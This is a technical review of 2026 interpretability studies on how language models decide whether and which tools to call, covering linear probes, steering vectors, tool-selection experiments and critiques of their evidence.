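Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, wrote 15 kinds of task at three levels of difficulty. Easy tasks include naming the capital of France or computing a small sum, and hard ones include giving facts about invented entities or doing trillion-scale arithmetic. They had six Qwen and Llama models answer without tools, and labeled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. They then fitted a logistic regression to the hidden states at the last token of 900 prompts, before the model had written anything.

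On 2,250 new tasks, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. These probes read all layers at once, so their weights do not define a direction in any single layer. Probes on the middle layer alone scored somewhat lower, at 0.835 to 0.921.

Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose a sentence to begin the model's reply, such as "I need to use a tool for this question." On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. They also tried choosing the sentence by the model's own probability of starting a tool call. At about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B was 85.6% accurate with this method and 90.4% accurate with the probe. The hidden states therefore contained information about whether a tool was needed that the model's own call probability did not fully reflect. But the experiment changed the text of the reply, not the representation,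 so it doesn't show that the model uses the probe's directions.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports weaker results for GPT-OSS and Gemma. Its probes separated steps that required a tool from steps that didn't with about 75% accuracy for GPT-OSS and about 71% for Gemma, where guessing would give about 50%.

### How far needing and calling diverge

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, compared whether a model needs a tool with whether it calls one. They counted a question as needing a tool if the model got it wrong at least once in ten attempts without one. They then offered four models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, and recorded whether each model made a call. The models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they needed on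 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the TruthfulQA questions.

To score their probes, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $d$ count the correct positive and negative predictions, and $b$ and $c$ count the false positives and false negatives. The coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions unrelated to the label, and −1 if every prediction is wrong. It is more informative than accuracy when one label is much more common than the other, as with Qwen3-8B, which needed the calculator for only 14.5% of the problems.

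The same formula can measure how well a model's calls match its needs, if we treat each call as a prediction that the tool is needed. The last column applies it to the arithmetic counts:

| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | MCC of calls with need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 438 | 140 | 1,526 | 1,896 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 253 | 581 | 481 | 2,685 | 0.16 |
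| Llama-3.1-8B | 419 | 1,204 | 335 | 2,042 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 526 | 1,559 | 600 | 1,315 | −0.07 |

Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator for 25% of the problems that needed it and 31% of those that didn't. On TruthfulQA, the four correlations are between 0.06 and 0.23.

Cheng and colleagues fitted separate probes for necessity and action at every layer, for each of the last 20 tokens of the question. The action probes reached a correlation of 0.4 or more on held-out questions at most layers and positions in nearly every model. The necessity probes did about as well on arithmetic for most models, mainly in the middle and late layers, but on TruthfulQA they reached that level at far fewer positions. In Llama-3.1-70B, where they tested all 80 layers at five positions, the shares were as follows:

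| Probe | Positions with MCC of at least 0.4, arithmetic | Positions with MCC of at least 0.4, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 86% | 40% |
| Action | 99% | 90% |

In some middle layers the necessity and action probes pointed in partly similar directions, but at the last token in the late layers they were almost perpendicular. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the cosine between them at the last layer was −0.02 for arithmetic and 0.03 for TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues took the necessity probe's prediction at that position as the model's assessment of whether it needed a tool. In most cases where the model called a tool it didn't need, or didn't call one it needed, this prediction was right. They call this mismatch between assessment and action a "knowing-doing gap".

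The perpendicular directions add little to this argument. Probes for two barely correlated labels usually point in unrelated directions, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The angle is therefore mostly a result of the weak correlation already found between the model's tool calls and its need for a tool.

Calling this "knowing" also assumes that the probe reads an assessment the model has made. The probe might instead combine simpler features, such as the number of digits in a problem. Cheng and colleagues did not steer along the necessity direction, because no output directly shows the model's assessment. But if adding the necessity vector made the model call tools more often, that would be evidence that the model uses this information to decide.

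### Difficulty, topic or decision

Needing a tool is a kind of difficulty, so a probe for tool necessity has to detect difficulty of some sort. The important question is whether it detects the model's own limits or only signs of difficulty that anyone could see in the text.

Sun and colleagues' probes did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones, since AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.96 within each level of difficulty. But each level contained the same 15 kinds of task as the training data. If a model fails most hashing tasks and passes most geography tasks, a probe can succeed by recognising the topic. Sun and colleagues also fitted probes on three of the five kinds of task in a category and found that these controlled tool calls about as well as the original probes, but they evaluated them on all five kinds, including the three used for fitting.

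A better test applied the Qwen3-4B probe, without refitting, to six question-answering datasets. AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80, still well above chance and, on most of the datasets, close to that of probes fitted on the new data. This is evidence that the signal isn't tied to the original topics, but the probe could still be relying on cues in the wording, such as an obscure name that marks a question as difficult. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out such cues. Cheng and colleagues' weaker results on TruthfulQA also suggest that probes rely partly on the wording, because an arithmetic problem's length and numbers indicate its difficulty, while a factual question's wording usually doesn't. Neither study compares its probes with a classifier given only the text, which would show how much of their accuracy depends on the model's internal state.

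Whether a model calls a tool is easier to separate from the difficulty and topic of the request. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb, such as one request to "write" a function and another to "discuss" it. They kept 500 pairs for which Qwen3-8B called the tool on the first request and answered in text on the second. Both requests in a pair have the same task, difficulty and available tool, so none of these can explain a difference in the hidden states.

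When single hidden states were copied from the "write" run into the "discuss" run, the verb's own position mattered most in early layers and the last position of the prompt mattered most in later ones. Copying the state at that last position after layer 24 made the model call the tool for every held-out pair. But the verb also changes what the user wants, so the state might encode "do this" as opposed to "explain this", rather than the decision to call the tool. It is therefore important to test whether the same vector works on requests without such verbs.

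### Steering the rate of tool calls

Cheng and colleagues steered two models along the action probe's direction in cases where need and action did not match. This changed the action in 94.5% to 100% of cases, except when they tried to make Qwen3-8B run needed searches on TruthfulQA, where the action changed in 66.2%. They had first tried several steering strengths, and they report no comparison with random vectors.

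Gong and colleagues averaged the difference between "write" and "discuss" states over 300 pairs, then added or subtracted this vector at the last position of new prompts.

| Setting | Calls stopped by subtracting | Calls induced by adding |
|---|---|---|
| New coding requests | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database and email tools | 100% | 100% |
| Long customer-service conversations | 36.7% | 70.0% |
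| Requests without an instruction verb | 93.1% | not tested |

For the other tools, the vector was rescaled, and a random vector of the same length changed no decisions. In the long conversations, which had 16 to 43 tools, random vectors changed at most 1.5% of decisions. The results for conversations and for requests without verbs are good evidence that the vector represents more than the contrast between "write" and "discuss". The drop to 36.7% shows that one vector of fixed length does not control decisions equally well in every context.

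The vector seems to work mainly by removing a suppressing signal. Instructions on how to format a call create a strong tendency to make one. With those instructions alone, the model called the tool for nearly every coding task. Verbs such as "discuss" activate features that counteract this tendency, and the vector points opposite to their combined effect. Later attention heads and MLPs respond to the change, so the vector does more than directly raise the score of the token that opens a call.

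In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) ranked ordinary trivia, arithmetic, and string and date questions by the model's probability of opening a tool call. They then subtracted the average hidden state of the bottom tenth from that of the top tenth. They selected these tenths separately within each type of question, so the difference cannot simply reflect the topic.

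Without steering, the five models called tools on 7% to 83% of questions. Subtracting twice the vector reduced the rate to zero in every model. Adding twice the vector raised it to 82% in Qwen3-4B and 100% in the other four, though Gemma and GPT-OSS sometimes called tools that did not exist. The vector also suppressed calls to six tools absent from the data used to find it, and for five of them it had a stronger effect than a vector fitted to that tool. When Qwen3-4B had a working search tool, steering raised its accuracy on obscure trivia from 29% to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question.

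### Whether one direction is enough

One direction is enough to change how often these models call tools, but the decision may also depend on other things. To test whether the component along that direction determines the decision alone, Chen and colleagues set it to the same value for every question. If it did, a high enough value should always produce a call. In Gemma, raising the component from two standard deviations below its usual average to three above increased the call rate from 1% to 100%. In Qwen3-4B, the same change increased the call rate only from 1% to 16%.

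They suggest that the decision also depends on other information specific to each question. But the test may have moved Qwen3-4B's hidden states a shorter distance than steering did. If questions are spread roughly normally along the direction, the averages of the top and bottom tenths of questions can be up to 3.5 standard deviations apart. Adding twice the vector could then move a state by up to seven standard deviations, while the test moved states by at most three.

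Chen and colleagues also tested whether the direction carries information about whether the model needs the tool. Given a search tool, Gemma searched for 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 69% of those about popular ones. When they removed the component along the direction, the rates rose to 99% and 97%. They conclude that the signal separating known from unknown subjects lies along this direction. However, removing the component pushed both rates close to 100%, which left almost no room for a difference. Setting the component to a value that keeps the call rate near 50% would be a fairer test.

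In an earlier paper, *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) estimated separate vectors for running code, searching and asking the user a question. They instructed models to begin each step with a heading, such as "Reasoning" or "Code", and compared hidden states at the headings. Across five models, the cosine similarities between a model's three vectors ranged from 0.32 to 0.64. The vectors partly depend on format. A vector fitted to these headings removed 64% of code calls when the model used a different output format, but a vector fitted to that other format removed only 16% when the model used headings.

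Chen and colleagues interpreted the differences between the vectors as evidence that the tools have largely distinct representations. They also compared the 10% of coordinates with the largest values in each vector. For pairs of tools, the shared coordinates made up 11% to 23% of the two sets combined. They consider this overlap low, but it would be only about 5% for two random sets.

Cosines of this size are compatible with a shared direction. If each tool vector were the sum of a shared part and an equally long part of its own, with all these parts perpendicular to each other, any two tool vectors would have a cosine of 0.5, like the mammal and bird vectors. Adding the shared part would make calls more likely without favouring a particular tool. The later steering results fit this, since 90% to 100% of the calls in steered Qwen3-4B still went to the tool that suited the question.

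Even for one tool, the best direction for reading the decision may not be the best for changing it. Chen and colleagues compared several equal-length vectors that separate code headings from reasoning headings in Llama-3.1-70B, using each one to steer the model away from code calls.

| Direction | AUROC | Code calls per problem after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.945 | 0.24 |
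| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.24 |
| Random vector | 0.614 | 1.68 |
| Probe fitted on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.76 |

The probe separated the headings perfectly but reduced calls by only 26% relative to a random vector, while the difference of means reduced them by 86%. Marks and Tegmark found a similar contrast for truth. The distinction between reading and writing vectors could explain both results.

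## The choice among fifteen tools

Steering a model to call tools more often doesn't determine which tool it calls. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that determine the choice of tool. In their main test, they give a model a list of fifteen tools, including a weather service, a calculator, an alarm clock, email and a translator, and try to switch its call from each tool to each of the others.

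### One vector per tool

Wu and colleagues wrote three requests for each tool, such as "Set alarm for 7am." and "Convert 100 USD to EUR." Each prompt lists the fifteen tools, gives one request, and ends with the start of a tool call, up to the quotation mark that opens the tool's name. The model then only has to name a tool. They read and change the hidden state at that quotation mark.

A tool vector $v_k$ is the average of these hidden states over two requests for tool $k$. To read the tool from a new hidden state $h$, they pick the tool vector with the highest cosine to $h$. To steer the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they add a multiple of the difference between the two tool vectors:

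$$h' = h + \alpha\,(v_b - v_a)$$

This steering direction is a difference of means for one pair of tools. If $h$ starts exactly at $v_a$, a strength of $\alpha = 0.5$ moves it halfway to $v_b$, and $\alpha = 1$ moves it all the way. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the success rate passed 50% at strengths between 0.50 and 0.61. This is roughly what we would expect if the models named the tool whose vector is closest to $h$.

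The main test used $\alpha = 0.7$ and applied steering once, after the last layer. It used the third request for each tool, which had not contributed to the tool vectors. Each of the fifteen requests could be steered toward any of the fourteen other tools, which gives 210 ordered pairs.

| Model | Switches to the target's full name | Share | Share counting only the first token | Target named without steering |
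|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 118 | 56% | 83% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 154 | 73% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 163 | 78% | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 153 | 73% | 100% | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 149 | 71% | 88% | 3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 161 | 77% | 98% | 0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 163 | 78% | 99% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 126 | 60% | 81% | 0 |

Without steering, the models named the target in at most 3 of the 210 pairs, or about 1%. Steering three of the models with random vectors of the same length produced the target in at most 2 pairs.

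The rates are less precise than they would be with 210 independent tests, because each request and each target appears in fourteen pairs. Resampling both requests and targets gives Gemma 3 4B a 95% interval from 35% to 77%. Holding out a different request lowered the model's count to 104 or 80, so the choice of requests matters too.

After steering switches the tool, the call's arguments usually change to suit the new one. When steering switched the request "Set alarm for 7am." from the alarm to the directions service, Qwen 3 4B generated a call for a route from "home" to "work". But writing the target tool's name into the prompt had about the same effect. In Gemma 3 4B, the arguments fitted the target tool in 70% of 30 pairs with either method. The arguments seem to follow from the name, so they are not separate evidence that steering changed the model's plan.

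### First tokens and full names

The abstract of the May 2026 version gave success rates of 93% to 100% for models with at least 4 billion parameters. The figures have fallen since then mainly because Wu and colleagues now require the target's full name, whereas they previously accepted outputs that contained only its first token. Four of the fifteen names begin with "get" (get_weather, get_stock_price, get_news and get_directions), so an output of get_weather counted as a success when the model was steered towards get_directions. The first-token rule gives 81% to 100% on the same 210 pairs.

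The four names that begin with "get" also limit how often steering can produce the correct full name. Steering after the last layer affects only the next token, so once the model has written "get", it completes the name without steering. If the request was for one of the four "get" tools, the model completes that tool's name. If the request was for another tool, the model completes "get" the same way whichever of the four was the target, so the full name can be correct for at most one of them.

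| Requested tool | Target | Pairs | Most that can succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | One of the eleven other names | 154 | 154 |
| One of the four "get" tools | Another "get" tool | 12 | 0 |
| One of the eleven others | A "get" tool | 44 | 11 |
| All | | 210 | 165 |

The shared token therefore rules out 12 pairs among the four tools and 33 that start from the other eleven. If models complete names as they did in this experiment, the ceiling is 165 pairs, or 79%. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 14B each reached 163 of these. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B fell well short, so they must also fail for other reasons. Some requests, such as "Calculate 15 * 37.", keep the model from switching away from the original tool.

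When the researchers renamed the tools so that every name began differently, Gemma 3 4B switched in 187 of the 210 pairs, Qwen 3 4B in 188 and Llama 3.1 8B in 165. When they named the tools tool_00 to tool_14, no model switched in more than two pairs. A push on the first token can't choose among names that all begin with "tool_", so the drop probably doesn't mean that the models represented the tools much worse.

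### Choosing or naming

Steering at the last layer could switch the model's choice of tool merely by raising the score of a name. The output direction in this test is $w_b - w_a$, where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the output rows for the first tokens of the two names, adjusted for the model's final rescaling. At the last layer, adding a vector perpendicular to this direction gives tool $b$ no advantage over tool $a$.

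The May abstract located the effect in the output row for the target's first token. Wu and colleagues have since repeated the comparison at eight depths in three models. They added four vectors of equal length: the steering direction, the steering direction without its component along the output direction, the output direction, and a random direction. The table gives the number of switches out of 210 with the renamed tools.

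| Model and layer | Depth | Steering direction | Without its output component | Output direction | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, 20 | 61% | 108 | 101 | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 23 | 70% | 170 | 101 | 203 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 33 | 100% | 187 | 1 | 210 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, 24 | 69% | 123 | 103 | 69 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, 28 | 80% | 183 | 147 | 175 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, 35 | 100% | 188 | 2 | 210 | 2 |
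| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 | 52% | 63 | 60 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 22 | 71% | 160 | 130 | 197 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 31 | 100% | 165 | 1 | 210 | 1 |

At the last layer, the output direction always works, and the steering direction stops working when its component along the output direction is removed, even though that component is small (the cosine between the two directions is only 0.13 to 0.25). But both results follow from how the output layer computes logits, and would be the same however the model had made its choice.

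The middle layers are more informative. At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, the steering direction produced about three times as many switches as the output direction, and almost as many switches remained after the researchers removed its output component. In another run with the original names, they removed its components along all fifteen tools' output directions. At the layers where the steering direction most outperformed the output direction, 92% to 100% of the switches remained.

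They had picked those layers using the same requests, which favours the steering direction. The direction still did better on held-out requests at the same layers. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, it switched 83 and 87 pairs, while the output row of the target's name alone switched 0 and 5.

This test separates choosing from naming at only one or two of the eight depths in each model, where the steering direction has a wide lead over the output direction. At earlier layers, neither direction has much effect, and at later layers the output direction works better. Even where the steering direction leads, the test only excludes a *direct* effect on the name's score. A middle layer could already contain the upcoming name in a form that later layers translate into output scores, and steering would then still change the name rather than an earlier choice.

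Like *Tool Calling*, *Steerable but Not Decodable* found directions that steer a model before the output layer can decode them. It studied function vectors, which are differences of means that represent a task, such as translating a word. Across 12 tasks and six models, these vectors often steered the model even though applying the output layer to the intermediate hidden states never gave the right answer.

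Wu and colleagues also checked how much of the natural difference between two requests lies along the steering direction, which they had estimated from other requests. They took two requests for different tools, subtracted one hidden state from the other, and added all or part of the difference to the first run. At layer 24 of Qwen 3 4B, the whole difference closed 70% of the gap between the first-token logits of the two tools. The part along the steering direction closed 52%, the rest of the difference closed 24%, and a random vector closed about 1%.

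Across five models, the whole difference closed at least a fifth of the gap at 29 layers. At those layers, the part along the steering direction had 30% to 84% of the full effect. It also made up 46% to 86% of the difference's length, which makes a large effect less surprising. Relative to its length, this part had a larger effect than the rest at all 29 layers, though by less than 10% at two of them. The model's choice therefore lies partly along the direction between two tool vectors, but other parts of the hidden state also contribute.

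The choice seems to reach the quotation mark through attention, at about the depth where the steering direction starts to work. Replacing the output of a single attention layer at that position closed 44% of the gap at layer 23 of Gemma 3 4B and 41% at layer 24 of Qwen 3 4B.

### The arrangement of the tool vectors

If the fifteen tool vectors formed a regular simplex, each of the fourteen principal directions would account for 7.1% of the variance. The actual vectors are less evenly spread:

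| Principal directions | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Regular simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27.5% | 21.0% | 7.1% |
| First three | 51.3% | 48.6% | 21.4% |
| First five | 67.5% | 64.5% | 35.7% |
| First ten | 92.5% | 90.2% | 71.4% |

The averages for the fifteen tools have 90% of their variance in ten or eleven dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a circle. But this arrangement may have little to do with tools. The researchers kept the list of tools in the prompt and replaced the requests with remarks on fifteen unrelated subjects, such as Roman history and quantum physics. The averages for those subjects were even more concentrated, with 90% of their variance in seven to nine dimensions.

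A tool could have its own direction that favours it regardless of which tool the request calls for. Wu and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average of all fifteen tools' vectors from the target tool's vector. With the original names, the resulting direction produced 68% to 80% as many switches as the pairwise direction at the last layer. It produced 51% to 63% as many at the middle layers where the pairwise direction most outperformed the output direction.

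The shortfall isn't evidence against separate directions, because we would expect it even if the fifteen vectors formed a regular simplex. Suppose they do, with each vector at distance 1 from their average, and suppose the model names the tool with the closest vector. For a state at $v_a$ to become closer to $v_b$, its dot product with $v_b - v_a$ has to increase by more than 1.07. At the strength used here, a push along $v_b - v_a$ increases it by 1.50, but a push of the same length in the direction from the average to $v_b$ increases it by only 1.10. This is barely enough, and the state for a slightly unusual request would remain closer to $v_a$.

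The researchers arranged the list of tools in five different orders to separate the effect of a tool's identity from that of its position. In the five models they tested, identity accounted for 15% to 18% of the variance in the vectors and position for 3% to 4%, leaving most of the variance unexplained. Identity mattered more than position here, unlike in the lists of facts about people and foods, where order of mention determined which steering vector worked.

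The vectors also still work after some changes to the prompt. When the researchers added or removed five tools from the list, the old vectors still switched at least 18 of 20 pairs in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, but only 11 in Llama 3.1 8B. In a small test with five tools and ten pairs per language, vectors built from English requests switched 90% to 100% of calls for requests in Chinese, Japanese, French and Spanish. Building the vectors from unclear requests, such as "Should I bring a jacket to Oslo?", had a larger effect, reducing successful switches in Gemma 3 4B from 28 of 30 to 12.

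### Reading the tool or the request

The evidence from reading is weaker than the evidence from steering. Four base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, were tested on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where each test offered about four candidate tools. The closest tool vector belonged to the right tool in 61% to 82% of cases, but the models produced the right name only 2% to 10% of the time. According to the May abstract, this suggests that a model learns to represent the right tool before it learns to name it.

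However, a small sentence encoder, a separate model that turns text into a vector, identified the right tool in 81% of cases from the request, without the list of tools or the language model's hidden states. The base models' hidden states may therefore contain only the meaning of the request. In three instruction-tuned models, the tool read from the hidden state was correct in 53% to 74% of cases, compared with 90% to 95% for the models' own calls. On MetaTool, a benchmark with ten similar tools per request, reading the hidden state was more accurate than the sentence encoder for only one of three models.

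To separate the request from the choice, Wu and colleagues kept the request the same and deleted the tool it called for. The models then named another tool from the list in 35 of 45 cases. At the last layer, the hidden state was closest to the replacement tool's vector in 22 of these 35 cases after the deletion, compared with only 7 before it. At a middle layer the difference was smaller, with 16 cases after the deletion and 8 before. An encoder that sees only the request would give the same reading both times, so the hidden state depends on the available tools as well as on the request.

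Another test used tools that all concern a single topic. The airline section of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, has fourteen tools for tasks such as booking, changing or cancelling a flight. For each model, the test included only the five to nine tools that the model used at least ten times. A linear probe on the hidden state just before each tool name predicted the tool with 61% to 89% accuracy in five models, at least 32 percentage points better than always guessing the most frequent tool.

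The probe can't have worked by distinguishing requests about flights from requests about music. But requests on the same topic still ask for different things, and a request to cancel a flight usually contains the word "cancel". Wu and colleagues report no sentence-encoder results for this test, so it rules out only the broad topic as an explanation.

A further check replaced the airline tools' names with arbitrary labels, act_A to act_N, then reassigned the labels so that every tool's label changed. A probe fitted under one assignment worked equally well under the other, so it did not depend on the upcoming name. It could still have been detecting the content of the request rather than the choice of tool. With at most 59 test examples per model, the check could also have missed a small difference in performance between the two assignments.

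Steering answers the objection about topics better. When both tools in a pair were specific to airlines, steering produced the full tool name in 52% of cases in Gemma 3 4B and 44% in Qwen 3 4B, compared with 70% and 60% for all pairs in the airline list.

### Similar tools and longer lists

Steering often fails between tools that do nearly the same thing. In Gemma 3 4B, it never succeeded among ten similar sports tools from ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces. Similar tools have nearly parallel vectors, so the vector from one to another is short, and noise from the example requests makes up more of it.

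Other tests do not separate similarity of names from similarity of function. In a test of twelve pairs, steering from send_email to send_message failed every time in three models, but these names also share their first word. Steering from get_weather to fetch_weather worked in two of four trials in every model, although the cosine between their vectors was at least 0.97. On MetaTool, steering switched between 64% and 68% of calls to another of the ten similar tools. The rate was lower, between 47% and 57%, for the third of the pairs whose vectors were most similar.

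The problem with shared names is worse in ToolBench, where Wu and colleagues took three tools from each of five domains and the three names in a domain all begin with the same token. Steering between domains reached the right domain in 29 of 30 attempts in Gemma 3 4B, 30 in Qwen 3 4B and 25 in Llama 3.1 8B. It reached the intended tool in only 12, 11 and 8 attempts, about as many as picking at random among the domain's three tools would. A direction built from the averages of the two domains succeeded on exactly the same attempts, so the part of the vector specific to a tool added nothing. Since steering after the last layer can set only the shared first token, these results don't show whether the models represent the three tools separately.

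Steering gave intermediate results on new requests for airline and retail tools, producing the full target name in 8 to 19 of 30 pairs. Random vectors produced it at most once. The two lists have fourteen and fifteen tools, close to the size of the main list, but only nine tools in each had vectors.

The researchers also lengthened the list to as many as 150 tools:

| Tools in the list | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Lowest first-token score in eight models |
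|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 67% | 75% | 63% | 95% |
| 50 | 62% | 60% | 58% | 95% |
| 100 | 58% | 47% | 58% | 95% |
| 150 | 20% | 23% | 25% | 90% |

The three middle columns count full names over 60 pairs, and the last column uses only 20 pairs. A rate of 20% to 25% is still far above the 0.7% expected from naming one of 150 tools at random. Because the first-token scores stay high, much of the decline probably comes from more names sharing their first token. Testing whether the vectors themselves become crowded, as position vectors did in long lists of facts, would require giving all 150 tools names with different first tokens.

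### Predicting wrong calls

If the model tends to name the tool with the closest vector, its calls should be least reliable when the two closest vectors are almost equally close. Wu and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest cosines on BFCL and used it to predict which calls would name the wrong tool. They compared this gap with two margins computed from the model's probabilities, one between the first tokens of the two most likely names and one between the full names, and scored all three by AUROC.

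| Model | Wrong calls | Gap between cosines | First-token margin | Full-name margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 495 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13 of 496 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61 of 455 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 469 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The gap predicts errors better than the first-token margin does, and the difference is clear in every model except Qwen 3 4B. In samples this small, the gap is not measurably better than the full-name margin, so the tool vectors may contain no information about errors beyond what is in the output probabilities. But the gap is faster to compute, taking less than a tenth of a millisecond once the model has read the prompt. Scoring every full name takes more than twice as long as reading the prompt.

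Using the reading to override tool calls has not helped so far. On twenty airline tasks, the researchers replaced the model's call whenever the closest tool vector belonged to another tool. Across five models, the success rate changed by −30 to +5 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant.

A probe trained on past errors can do better than the gap. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to the hidden state at the last token of the completed call to tell correct calls from incorrect ones. They ran 18 models on BFCL and analysed those that were right more than 80% of the time. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and the middle to late layers gave the best results. Models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher than models with around 8 billion.

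These probes aren't directly comparable to the cosine gap, because they read the call after the model has written it and also detect wrong arguments. Many kept an AUROC above 0.75 on types of error not seen in training. This suggests that a single direction for "something is wrong with this call" covers several kinds of mistake. Such a direction is binary and doesn't identify the tool the model should have called.

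### Other studies of tool selection

No independent study covered here steers or reads a choice among fifteen or more tools. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Structured but Silent*, with eight classes. They classified what each request requires, before the model had seen any particular tool, by three yes-or-no properties: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. They fitted a separate linear probe for each property to the hidden state just before the reply.

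In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of new requests, compared with 12.5% for guessing. On 220 requests with misleading wording, they beat the best text-only classifier by 20 to 24 percentage points. One of these requests mentions a report called "Current Stock" but also gives the number it asks for, so the model doesn't need to look anything up. Most of the evidence on tool calls lacks a comparison with a text-only baseline.

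The eight-way accuracy adds little to the three binary results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the separate accuracies were 97.3%, 97.3% and 99.2%. If the probes' errors were independent, all three would be right 93.9% of the time, and the measured eight-way accuracy was 94.0%. These three properties also would not be enough to distinguish a weather service from a news service. Choo and colleagues also labelled what the request requires, not what the model goes on to do.

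In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) asked why models choose the wrong tool when the right one is in the prompt. Three models made 198 errors on 900 BFCL tasks. In 80% of these errors, the model paid more attention to the description of the right tool than to any other. Chance would give 21%, which corresponds to about five tools per task. Chen's own controlled tasks mostly used six tools.

Chen then tried to correct the errors. Moving the right tool to the top of the list corrected 18% of them, and listing it twice corrected 17%. Increasing the model's attention to the right tool corrected 91%, as did adding a steering vector for it. Raising the score of the tool's name corrected 59%. Chen concludes that the models find the right tool but fail to choose it.

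The corrections support this conclusion less than they seem to, because the experimenter used the known right tool to set up each intervention. Strong interventions can also produce wrong calls. Increasing attention to a wrong tool made the models choose it, and Wu and colleagues turned correct calls into incorrect ones in most of their pairs. If the two most effective interventions had each corrected a random 91% of the errors, their overlap (the number of errors both corrected, divided by the number corrected by at least one) would have been 0.83. The actual overlap was 0.87, which Chen cites as a sign that they corrected largely the same errors. The attention measurements are better evidence that the models had not overlooked the right tool.

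An assistant often calls several tools in a row, using the result of one call as an argument for another. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, looked for these links in Qwen3-32B. Using 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 retail conversations, they fitted a linear probe on the model's hidden states to predict whether the later call used the result of the earlier one. The probe had an AUROC of 0.869. The order of the calls alone gave 0.792, and a classifier that also used the tools' names and overlaps in the text gave 0.830, so most of the probe's performance was possible without the hidden states.

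Sun and Kazakov then replaced the hidden states at one call with those from a different conversation. This changed the probe's output at a later call that they had not altered, so the information had passed forward through the model. The tool the model called did not change.

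## Exceptions to single directions in weekdays, months and stored tokens

Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some small recurrent networks store the tokens of a sequence at different magnitudes instead of along different directions. Lee and colleagues list both, along with numbers arranged in a spiral, as counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Of these cases, a linear probe fails only on the recurrent networks. If a model arranged fifteen tools in a circle, like the weekdays, a linear probe would still tell them apart.

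### Three meanings of "non-linear"

Researchers call a representation non-linear for three reasons: it takes up more than one dimension, no linear probe can decode it, or no fixed vector makes a desired change to it. A representation can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a linear probe can read the truth of both affirmative and negated statements along one dimension, but no single vector turns both kinds from false to true. In Othello, linear probes fail to decode a disc's colour when the labels are "black" and "white", but succeed when the labels are "mine" and "yours".

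Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, so that neighbours are about 51 degrees apart. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday turns Monday into Tuesday, but no fixed vector turns every day into the next. If we add the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Friday, the result is closest to Thursday, because Friday is on the far side of the circle, where the same movement leads backwards through the week. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation.

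This matters for arithmetic with days but much less for switching tools. Switching from the calendar tool to the email tool requires only the vector between those two, and no "one tool later" operation has to work for every tool.

### Features that cannot be split

A circle takes up two dimensions, and so do two unrelated one-dimensional features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to tell these apart. It calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that pass one of two tests.

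The first test is separability, which means that the two parts are statistically independent:

$$p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b).$$

Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of places as an example. The second test is whether the feature is a mixture, meaning that for some share $w$ of inputs it lies in a flat space with fewer dimensions:

$$p(a, b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1 - w)\,p_2(a, b).$$

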